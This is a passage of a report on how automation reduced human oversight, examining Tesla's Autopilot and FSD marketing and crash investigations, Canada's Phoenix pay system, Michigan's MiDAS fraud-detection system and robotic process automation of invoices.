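In a proposed decision on 20 November 2025, the judge found both names misleading, but for different reasons. "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false", and Tesla had long compared it to an aircraft's autopilot, which still needs a pilot. But the judge thought Tesla was using the name's ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. The judge called "Full Self-Driving Capability" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally, and that the sentence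 about trips without any action by the driver described a future goal. The judge rejected the second argument because Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense.

In the finding most relevant to oversight, the judge wrote that the FSD name would probably lead a reasonable consumer to believe that the car could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention" (quoted in Weedston, 2025, *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading*). The judge did not have to decide whether Tesla's customers actually watched the road less.

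The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla's Fremont factory could keep operating, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. The judge decided against making Tesla repay customers because the case had not established a measurable financial loss.

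The judge had called the name "Autopilot" ambiguous and "Full Self-Driving Capability" false. Tesla had already changed the latter to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*, Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026, then stopped selling FSD for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had complied and would keep both licences.

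Tesla also asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court, in a complaint dated 13 February 2026, to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, and that the agency had known about both names for years without acting. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

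While the DMV was pursuing its case against Tesla, California's legislature passed a law on how manufacturers and dealers name and describe driver-assistance features. Section 24011.5 of the California Vehicle Code, in force since January 2023, applies to Level 2 systems from any manufacturer. It bars manufacturers and dealers from using language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car can function as an autonomous vehicle, or that the feature does something it does not do. They must also give buyers, and owners who add such a feature through a software update, a separate notice that names the feature and describes its functions and limitations. Manufacturers must supply dealers with recommended wording for the notice.

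According to a California State Senate fact sheet on the bill, the reason for the law is that a consumer who thinks an upgrade has made the car more automated "may pay less attention to monitoring the vehicle". To prove a violation, however, a regulator has to show only what the wording would lead a reasonable person to believe, not that any driver paid less attention.

### What drivers believe and where they look

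Survey evidence supports the judge's view of the names. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the brands. In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Teoh reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Most respondents had never used the system, so the results mostly show how the name affects people who have no experience with it.

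Tesla commissioned its own poll for the California case. About a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The article is openly hostile to Tesla and does not give the wording of the questions. If the figure is right, most buyers understood the names correctly but a large minority did not, so both sides can use it.

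The name explains less about the attitudes of people who own such cars. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), also at the IIHS, asked about 600 regular users of three systems whether they were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving. The share who were comfortable was 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a less boastful name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may influence owners more than the name does.

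In recordings of Autopilot users, drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on. *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) analyzes 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off and took over. They looked at the road less, and spent more time on things unrelated to driving, before the switch than after it. Because the comparison was between the same drivers in the same cars, the difference can't be explained by Tesla attracting inattentive drivers. However, drivers may have waited for an easy stretch of road before looking away, or taken over because the driving had become harder.

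Fridman and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They examined 18,928 occasions when drivers disengaged Autopilot and judged that 8,682 were responses to tricky situations. The drivers took over in time in all of these, so they may have looked away when little was happening and returned their attention when it mattered. But the study included only 21 cars, too few to learn much about the most dangerous failures, which are rare.

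The studies that recorded these drivers did not vary what the drivers had heard about the car. Drivers may relax because a machine is steering, regardless of what its maker calls it.

### The 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US safety regulator, spent more than two years investigating Autopilot crashes. It reviewed 956 and set aside about half, mostly for lack of data or because Autopilot had not played a part. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In 109 cases the regulator could determine when the hazard became visible, and in 59 of these it was in view for at least five seconds before the crash. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen.

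Five seconds is a long time to fail to notice a vehicle ahead, so these cases are good evidence of inattention. They cannot show how common inattention is, because crash records leave out inattentive drivers who looked up in time to avoid a crash.

NHTSA blamed the combination of Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and the many conditions in which it would operate, and considered Tesla an industry outlier for pairing the two. It also criticised the name, which it thought might lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist". It inferred this effect from the name and the crashes, and had no comparison group of drivers who used the same car with the system under another name.

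In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from major highways, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not change the name Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update worked, after crashes in cars that had received it. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it.

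### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

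In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 a federal judge rejected Tesla's attempt to overturn the verdict, as S&P Global's *US federal judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla* reports.

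McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. This is direct evidence of what he believed the car would do when he reduced his oversight, though he had a reason to share the blame with Tesla. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, should not have let it operate on that road, and had monitored the driver poorly. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault but did not divide that share among these allegations, so the figure does not measure the effect of the marketing.

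### Full Self-Driving under investigation

NHTSA has since turned its attention to FSD. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into crashes in glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million vehicles, into cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. By then it had connected 58 incidents to FSD, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries.

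In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its visibility investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). NHTSA's announcement lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency suspects that FSD fails to detect when its cameras' visibility is poor, and so fails to warn the driver. In July it asked Tesla for more data on whether the system alerts drivers "with sufficient time to respond" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). If the suspicion is right, drivers cannot wait for an alert before they start watching the road, because FSD may not give one when they most need to intervene.

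The number of reported crashes has risen. Tesla reported 236 crashes involving its driver assistance in July 2026, a record for one month, and four were fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) identified further deaths in federal filings and complained that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. These counts are hard to interpret because they include crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, they don't show where the driver was looking, and they will rise as people drive more miles with FSD even if each mile is as safe as before.

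Autopilot can also be engaged during a crash without controlling the car. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal accident investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla's main reply is that its cars crash less when the system is driving. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot engaged, compared with one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it and one per 702,000 miles for all cars in the United States. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a Tesla on Autopilot is about nine times safer than the average car.

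Tesla's crash rate for Autopilot is not directly comparable with the national rate. Drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where all drivers crash less often per mile. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones, and the average American car is older than the average Tesla. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, which removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage.

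Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. It could show that supervised automation is safe, which would be an important point in Tesla's favour, and it would suggest that any loss of attention has so far caused less harm than the automation has prevented. But it could not show how often the car would crash if nobody were watching, so a driver who takes "nine times safer" as a reason to look away is relying on a figure measured with drivers supervising.

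### From the name to the crash

There is strong evidence that Tesla overstated what its cars could do. A judge heard both sides and found one product name false and the other misleading, and the DMV agreed. Tesla's lawsuit could still overturn that finding, but it would not change the fact that the cars were Level 2 and needed constant supervision.

Evidence that drivers relied on the claims is patchier. It comes from McGee's testimony, Tesla's own poll and surveys of what people take the names to mean. Tesla says that in the DMV case "not one single customer came forward", though the DMV's exhibits included complaints from users. In a separate suit by buyers, a federal appeals court in October 2026 threw out the order that had let California customers sue as a group. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according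 to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers' individual legal claims may still be valid, but the decision shows how hard it is to prove that many separate buyers saw a marketing claim, let alone relied on it.

The case is weakest on whether Tesla's claims made drivers watch the road less. Drivers look away more with Autopilot on, but the cause could be the automation itself, months of trips without trouble, or Tesla's lenient checks on attention. A high share of Super Cruise users also treat their cars as self-driving, which suggests that these other causes are powerful. The Maryland experiment makes it likely that marketing contributes, but no one has measured how much it contributes among Tesla owners. Comparing drivers' attention before and after the name change in early 2026 might have offered a test, but Tesla changed its products and prices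 at nearly the same time, and people who had known a feature as Autopilot for years would not forget the name.

The crashes in NHTSA's file and the one in Key Largo establish that driver inattention has killed people. Nobody can say how many of those deaths would still have happened if the system had had a more modest name.

### Cameras that watch the driver

A manufacturer can keep drivers attentive regardless of how it markets the car. A small camera near the mirror or behind the wheel tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for more than a few seconds, the car flashes a warning, then sounds one, then slows down or temporarily locks the driver out of the feature. This sets a minimum level of oversight even for drivers who believe the car needs no help, because they lose access to the feature if they don't watch the road.

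The minimum oversight the car enforces depends on what it measures. For years Tesla relied on a sensor in the steering column that detected small tugs on the wheel, which shows that a hand is on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Tesla began using the cabin camera to check attention in 2021. An IIHS study published in 2024 followed 14 people who were new to Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them with at least one hand already on the wheel. They also learned the routine, and after the first week far fewer warnings escalated beyond the first reminder. Quick responses can mean that drivers are attentive, or that they have learned how little they need to do to silence an alert. Cameras may also miss inattention when a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

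In March 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor, including both of Tesla's, which were tested in versions older than the recall update. Weak monitoring was therefore common in the industry, including at companies whose product names implied less capability than Tesla's.

Tesla tightened its checks on drivers in the 2023 recall, but it has also loosened them. Bishop (2023) reports, in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, that a year before the recall Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed with a suggestion on Twitter that people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience should no longer get alerts about keeping their hands on the wheel, and that NHTSA looked into it. The proposal treats experience as a substitute for supervision, but 10,000 uneventful miles could make drivers overconfident, as half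 an hour did in Maryland.

In 2024 Tesla stopped asking FSD users for regular tugs on the wheel as long as the camera could see their eyes. Gaze is a better sign of attention than grip, so this did not clearly weaken oversight. Letting drivers text is harder to defend. In December 2025 Musk said the latest version of FSD would allow it, depending on surrounding traffic, although texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every American state. Drivers who pick up a phone and hear no warning may conclude that the car can drive without their supervision, even with the word "Supervised" on the screen.

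## Canada's Phoenix pay system and Michigan's MiDAS fraud system

Canada's federal government and the state of Michigan both gave computer systems work that trained staff had done, and both systems soon made errors on a large scale. This loss of oversight is harder to reverse than a driver's inattention, because a government department may need years to replace specialists it has eliminated. Auditors and judges later examined internal emails, test results, contracts and testimony. Their findings show who decided that fewer people were enough, and on what grounds, far more clearly than the Tesla record does.

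### Canada's plan for fewer pay advisors

In 2009 Canada's federal government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes the project. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, moved pay administration for 46 of the 101 departments and agencies to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and introduced new software, called Phoenix, in all of them. In June 2011 IBM won the contract to help design and install Phoenix, an adaptation of the commercial product PeopleSoft.

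Pay advisors process pay, advise employees and correct errors, so they oversee a pay system and act as fallback staff when it fails. The plan eliminated about 1,200 of their positions in departments and agencies and created 550 positions at the Pay Centre in Miramichi, 460 of them for pay advisors. The 55 departments and agencies outside the Pay Centre kept about 800 advisors. The government expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year from 2016–17, mostly by employing fewer advisors.

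The saving depended on a forecast of how many employees' files one advisor could handle. The average had been 184, and the department expected centralisation to raise it to 200 and Phoenix to raise it to at least 400. The Pay Centre was to serve 184,000 employees, so it would need 1,000 advisors at the old average, 920 after centralisation and at most 460 with Phoenix.

| Files per advisor | Origin of the figure | Advisors needed for 184,000 files |
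|---|---|---|
| 184 | Average before the changes | 1,000 |
| 200 | Forecast after centralisation | 920 |
| 400 | Forecast after Phoenix | 460 |
| 150 | Actual capacity in Miramichi, July 2015 | 1,227 |

The department forecast that centralisation would reduce the number of advisors needed by 80, and Phoenix by another 460. These figures are averages and don't exactly match the 1,200 eliminated positions, but most of the forecast staff saving depended on software that IBM had not yet built.

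### IBM's price and the missing functions

In spring 2012, after the planning phase, IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost $274 million. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls federal spending, had approved $155 million in 2009. The department did not consider asking for the other $119 million, although the expected savings would have covered it in about 20 months. If the department trusted its savings forecast, it had a good argument for the extra money, but a new request might have led the Treasury Board to re-examine that forecast.

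The three executives responsible for Phoenix worked with IBM to fit the project to the budget. They removed or deferred more than 100 important pay functions, left some functions untested and assigned fewer people to the project. They also shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two.

Phoenix therefore could not process retroactive pay when it started, such as the extra money owed to someone who has been filling in for a manager. It also could not calculate some kinds of pay automatically. Each missing function increased the need for pay advisors to do the work by hand. The executives nevertheless left the expected benefits unchanged.

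IBM's price was a warning that the system the department wanted would take far more work than it had budgeted for. IBM then agreed to build a reduced version, and the Auditor General does not report whether IBM explained how this would affect staffing. But the Auditor General attributes the forecast of 400 files to the department and reports no promise from IBM about the number of advisors. The Treasury Board approved the budget two years before IBM won its contract, so if the forecast was part of the original request, IBM was not yet the department's supplier when the department made it.

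The audit did not examine the events that led to the centralisation of pay advisors, apart from the expected efficiencies. It can show that the department justified the cut with its forecast, but not whether someone had already decided on the Miramichi centre, or on a number of jobs, for other reasons.

### What the department knew before launch

The department finished hiring advisors in Miramichi in January 2015. By July it knew that each could handle only about 150 files, and it could have used that figure to correct its forecast. Many experienced advisors had not moved to New Brunswick, and the Auditor General thought the shortfall was largely due to their replacements' lack of training and experience. The centre already had 92,000 files and could handle about 69,000.

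The executives did not hire more advisors or lower the number of files they expected each one to handle, and they transferred the remaining 92,000 files. The plan had assumed that Phoenix would double each advisor's output, from 200 files to 400. Starting from 150, output would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 to reach 400.

The department had identified 984 functions that pay advisors would need in Phoenix, and the auditors checked 111 of them. Thirty of those were missing when Phoenix launched. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested Phoenix as a whole. It had planned a pilot with one department, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because Phoenix had major defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch.

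On 11 February 2016, two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay and running the old system in parallel. The executives went ahead without considering its findings. A second consultancy, S.i. Systems, concluded that Phoenix was ready, but it had interviewed only project staff, from a list the executives had approved. The department's contingency plan, finished less than two weeks before launch, mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working altogether and did not cover what to do if it kept running but paid people the wrong amounts.

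Fourteen departments and agencies had raised serious concerns by 29 January, when officials briefed the government's deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run departments. The officials acknowledged more than 100 outstanding defects but said manual solutions were in place. They also warned against delay, partly because the government lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system running. These two arguments conflict, because manual solutions also need staff. Cutting fallback staff early can thus commit a deployer to a system before anyone knows whether it works.

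The clearest exaggeration of what Phoenix could do came from within the department. On 18 February the Phoenix executives told their deputy minister that everything was ready, and the briefing documents omitted the significant problems the executives knew about. A senior official with no independent source of information may find a subordinate's inflated claim as hard to check as a vendor's.

### Pay errors and the replacement system

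Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. About 30% of employees had an error in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, and about 51% did on 19 April 2017. By the end of June 2017, more than $520 million in over- and underpayments caused by errors remained unresolved, and the backlog of pay requests exceeded 494,500. The department opened satellite centres to add pay-processing capacity, partly reversing the plan to manage with fewer people.

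These error rates reflect the combined effects of the software, the data and the staff. Centralisation was already increasing the number of unprocessed requests before Phoenix, so a better system might still have performed poorly with so few experienced advisors. Comparing departments that used the Pay Centre with those that kept their own advisors could help separate the causes. The 2018 audit did not make that comparison because it covered decisions up to the launch.

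Canada is preparing to replace Phoenix with Dayforce. In 2026 the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* found that the planning was generally sound but the old problems were far from solved. On 30 September 2025 the Pay Centre still had a backlog of 233,653 transactions, two-thirds of them more than a year old, and unresolved errors could carry over into Dayforce. The department has a preliminary cost estimate of more than $4.2 billion and has not yet decided how to measure the savings.

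In January 2026 the department cut about three years from its schedule for moving everyone to Dayforce by 2034, partly to limit the cost and complexity of operating two pay systems for several years. Such an overlap is not necessarily parallel running, because some departments can use Phoenix while others use Dayforce without anyone comparing results for the same employees. But a gradual rollout still gives staff time to find faults in the first departments before the rest depend on the system. The Phoenix executives gave up most of that time when they moved the two launch dates closer together. The Auditor General warned that a shorter schedule for Dayforce could also create risks.

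### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits and recovers money it has paid by mistake, introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. FAST Enterprises supplied the software, and the consulting company CSG Government Solutions managed the project. For nearly two years, MiDAS could detect a discrepancy, issue a finding of fraud and start collecting money without any employee reading the file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described this process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* in December 2020.

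It began by comparing the wages an employer had reported with what the person had told the agency. The two could differ even when both were accurate. When the agency didn't know which weeks a person had earned wages in, a policy called income spreading let it divide them evenly over a period. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. Spread over the quarter, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $4,000 for those eight weeks. For Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, the agency's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

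MiDAS could also flag claimants who had calculated their earnings honestly. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report a weekly figure, but her employer had reported her actual earnings for each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic communication had 10 days to answer, and those who used mail had 14. Some no longer received benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts, and others had moved. The system reopened cases from as far back as 2007, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation.

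The agency had given FAST a set of "logic trees", fixed rules that led from each answer to a decision. If no answer arrived in time, the rules produced a finding that the person had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers produced the same finding, even if the person indicated the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether a person had intended to mislead.

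The system usually issued its decisions at night, followed by notices that did not explain the finding that the error was intentional. People had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for repayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits. If they did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages. After Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

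Some people had supplied information that would have cleared them. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that the agency lost or corrupted some data when it moved files from its old mainframe. Faxed documents went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read. An employee who opened the original file might have noticed the missing information.

### Error rates with and without staff

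The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own and found 93% of them wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 fraud cases, so the 93% figure comes from less than half of them.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers a later, larger review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

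| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments but wrong about fraud in most of the cases it decided alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise that a system finds overpayments to a buyer who needed it to identify fraud.

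The error rate was about half as high when an investigator took part. This does not show how many errors investigators prevented, because the agency did not assign cases at random and investigators may have received easier or stronger ones. But the reversal rate was still 44% with an investigator, so adding a person did not make the process reliable.

The court record suggests why. Staff who made fraud decisions applied the same logic trees as the computer, so they reached the same finding when a questionnaire went unanswered. CSG had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they considered it too punitive. In terms of the break-even formula, reviewers who have to follow a faulty rule catch almost none of the errors it causes, so paying for more reviewers prevents little loss.

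The agency also had little financial reason to look for these errors. Michigan Public reported that the agency's penalty fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The people it wrongly accused bore most of the loss, so human review might not have saved the agency money however often the system failed, at least until the refunds and lawsuits began.

### Why the agency had fewer people

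Michigan cut its unemployment staff a year before MiDAS started. The agency planned to lay off 179 temporary workers and up to 225 permanent ones, out of about 1,200, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). State officials cited lower federal funding and a caseload that had halved since 2009. CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012) reports that about half the states faced reduced federal funding as the economy recovered.

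The cuts weakened oversight. The Associated Press' *Michigan agency defends handling of unemployment fraud* (2013) reports that the agency's head, Steve Arwood, said the cuts had included 20 people whose main job was attending hearings. The agency had reportedly told officials to attend fraud hearings only when at least $15,000 was at stake.

Bridge Michigan instead says that MiDAS in essence replaced the employees who had left. In Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015), Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal-aid project for unemployed workers, also said that it replaced human adjudicators. Both are right that software took over decisions people had made. But a halved caseload and lost funding are enough to explain a one-third cut in staff, and the layoff figures do not show how many of those who left were adjudicators. The state signed its contract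 with FAST in August 2011, so managers knew during the layoffs that a new system was coming. That may have made permanent cuts easier to accept, but there is no evidence that it determined their size.

Michigan reduced oversight twice. It first cut staff when work and funding fell, and a year later stopped requiring an employee to decide whether someone had committed fraud. A vendor's influence is more plausible in the second change.

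### What Michigan asked for and what its vendors promised

Michigan's request for proposals required software to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", as quoted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, March 2021). The software also had to issue decisions when someone failed to return a questionnaire. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the state agency's aim as automating as many parts of the claims process as possible.

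CSG's role was contradictory. It helped write the request for proposals, but its separate advice on fraud detection was that the computer should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. That would have been better oversight than the agency adopted. However, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept one, so busy examiners would have had a reason to accept doubtful recommendations.

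FAST promised that its system would comply with state and federal law. The district court relied on that promise, and on FAST's work in building the system, when it ruled that a jury could find the company had helped cause the harm. The court's discussion of causation does not mention any promise that MiDAS would identify fraud accurately or let the agency employ fewer people. If FAST made such a promise, it would most likely be in the company's full proposal, which the court quotes only briefly.

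FAST's promise of legal compliance looks overstated. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that automated fraud decisions violated federal rules. But when federal officials challenged the practice, the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, defended it by citing the staff's own study of the regulations. That suggests the agency had formed its own view of the law and had not relied only on FAST's promise.

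Other documents provide less information about what the vendors promised before the system went live. The Michigan Department of Technology, Management and Budget's *Change Notice No. 11 to Contract No. 071B0200123* (2014), which extended CSG's contract, lists higher productivity and better customer service among the project's aims. A promotional case study summarized in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing* credits FAST's system with a 105% increase in "non-monetary determinations", the category that the agency's fraud team handled. It also reports better efficiency despite a smaller workforce. These claims describe results after the launch, so they cannot have caused the earlier decisions. They also show how a count of decisions can make a system look successful when many of the decisions are wrong.

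### The return of human review

Evidence against MiDAS began accumulating within months. In April 2014 an administrative law judge attributed a false fraud finding to a "glitch" in the new system, and other judges ruled similarly that year. In its May and September 2014 reports, CSG mentioned problems with converted data but mostly praised the system's efficiency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who directed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his superiors had not acted on his advice.

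Moffet-Massey turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after employees told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. Since then, trained staff have investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information. These practices became part of a court settlement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also passed a law that prohibits fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

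The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Some of these people had lost homes or gone bankrupt.

The federal lawsuit did not establish who was legally responsible. The 2021 ruling allowed the claims against FAST and CSG to continue without deciding whether either was liable. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors, holding that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). That ruling concerned whether the supervisors could be sued and did not find that MiDAS had been accurate.

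### Claims, targets and the loss of staff

The two governments caused similar harm, but they reduced oversight for different reasons.

| Link | Phoenix | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor overstated what the system could do | No sign of this in the audit, and IBM's price was a warning | FAST's promise of legal compliance looks overstated, but no promise about accuracy is known |
| The deployer relied on the claim | It relied on its own forecast of 400 files per advisor | It cited its own reading of the law, and reliance on FAST is unproven |
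| The claim caused the fall in oversight | The department's forecast and savings target explain the cut | Funding and caseloads explain the layoffs, and the state's own specification explains the automatic decisions |
| Harm or a reversal followed | Pay errors affected about half of employees, and the department added capacity | The agency reversed about 44,000 fraud findings and restored human decisions |

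Only the evidence of harm is strong in both cases. Vendors still contributed to the harm in Michigan, where FAST built the automatic process and CSG encouraged staff to find fraud more often. A vendor can help a customer remove human oversight by building what the customer requests, without exaggerating what its product can do.

The Phoenix case also offers partial evidence of how the executives would have responded to accurate information. They received a realistic price from IBM, a measurement of 150 files per advisor from their own centre and a warning from Gartner, but did not change the staffing plan in response to any of these. There is little reason to think that an honest statement from IBM about staffing would have had more effect.

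A savings target probably explains this better than optimism alone. The $70 million began as a forecast, based on what the department thought advisors could do with better software. The executives would have lowered a forecast when they removed functions and again when output in Miramichi fell short. Instead, they kept the figure and cut the project's functions and tests. The target affected oversight by justifying the loss of experienced staff and discouraging spending on the work that might have made the smaller staff sufficient.

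The evidence for a savings target is weaker in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency had lost funding and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Those pressures gave the agency reasons to automate fraud detection and collect more money, but they do not show that it had a fixed target for cutting staff. They may explain why managers for so long saw a large increase in fraud findings as success. Moffet-Massey later testified that, apart from "a hiccup here or there", MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do".

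## Robotic process automation in back offices

Canada and Michigan each replaced an old computer system with a new one. Many organisations choose the cheaper option of robotic process automation (RPA), which means keeping their old systems and adding software that operates them as a clerk would. The robots are programs that open applications, copy values from one screen, type them into another and click buttons, following rules that a developer wrote in advance. Because the robots use the same screens as the staff, the organisation doesn't have to alter the underlying systems. Most are used in back offices, the departments such as accounting and payroll that customers never see.

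### How a robot processes an invoice

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month, or about 500 each working day. For each one, a software robot opens the emailed file, finds the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date and the total, and looks up the matching purchase order. If the totals agree, the robot types the four values into the accounting system and clicks "Submit". If they differ or the robot cannot find a value, it puts the invoice in a queue for a person.

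The robot finds each box on the form by an internal label or a position that the developer recorded. If an update renames the "Submit" button, the robot can't find it and stops, which is inconvenient but obvious. A worse update puts a new box for the pre-tax amount where the total used to go. A robot that works by position then types the total into the wrong box, and the accounting system accepts it because any amount is valid there.

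Unusual invoices can also cause either kind of failure. An invoice without a purchase order goes to the queue. But a credit note that cancels a whole order shows the same total as the order, so the robot may record it as a second bill, even though the supplier owes the money.

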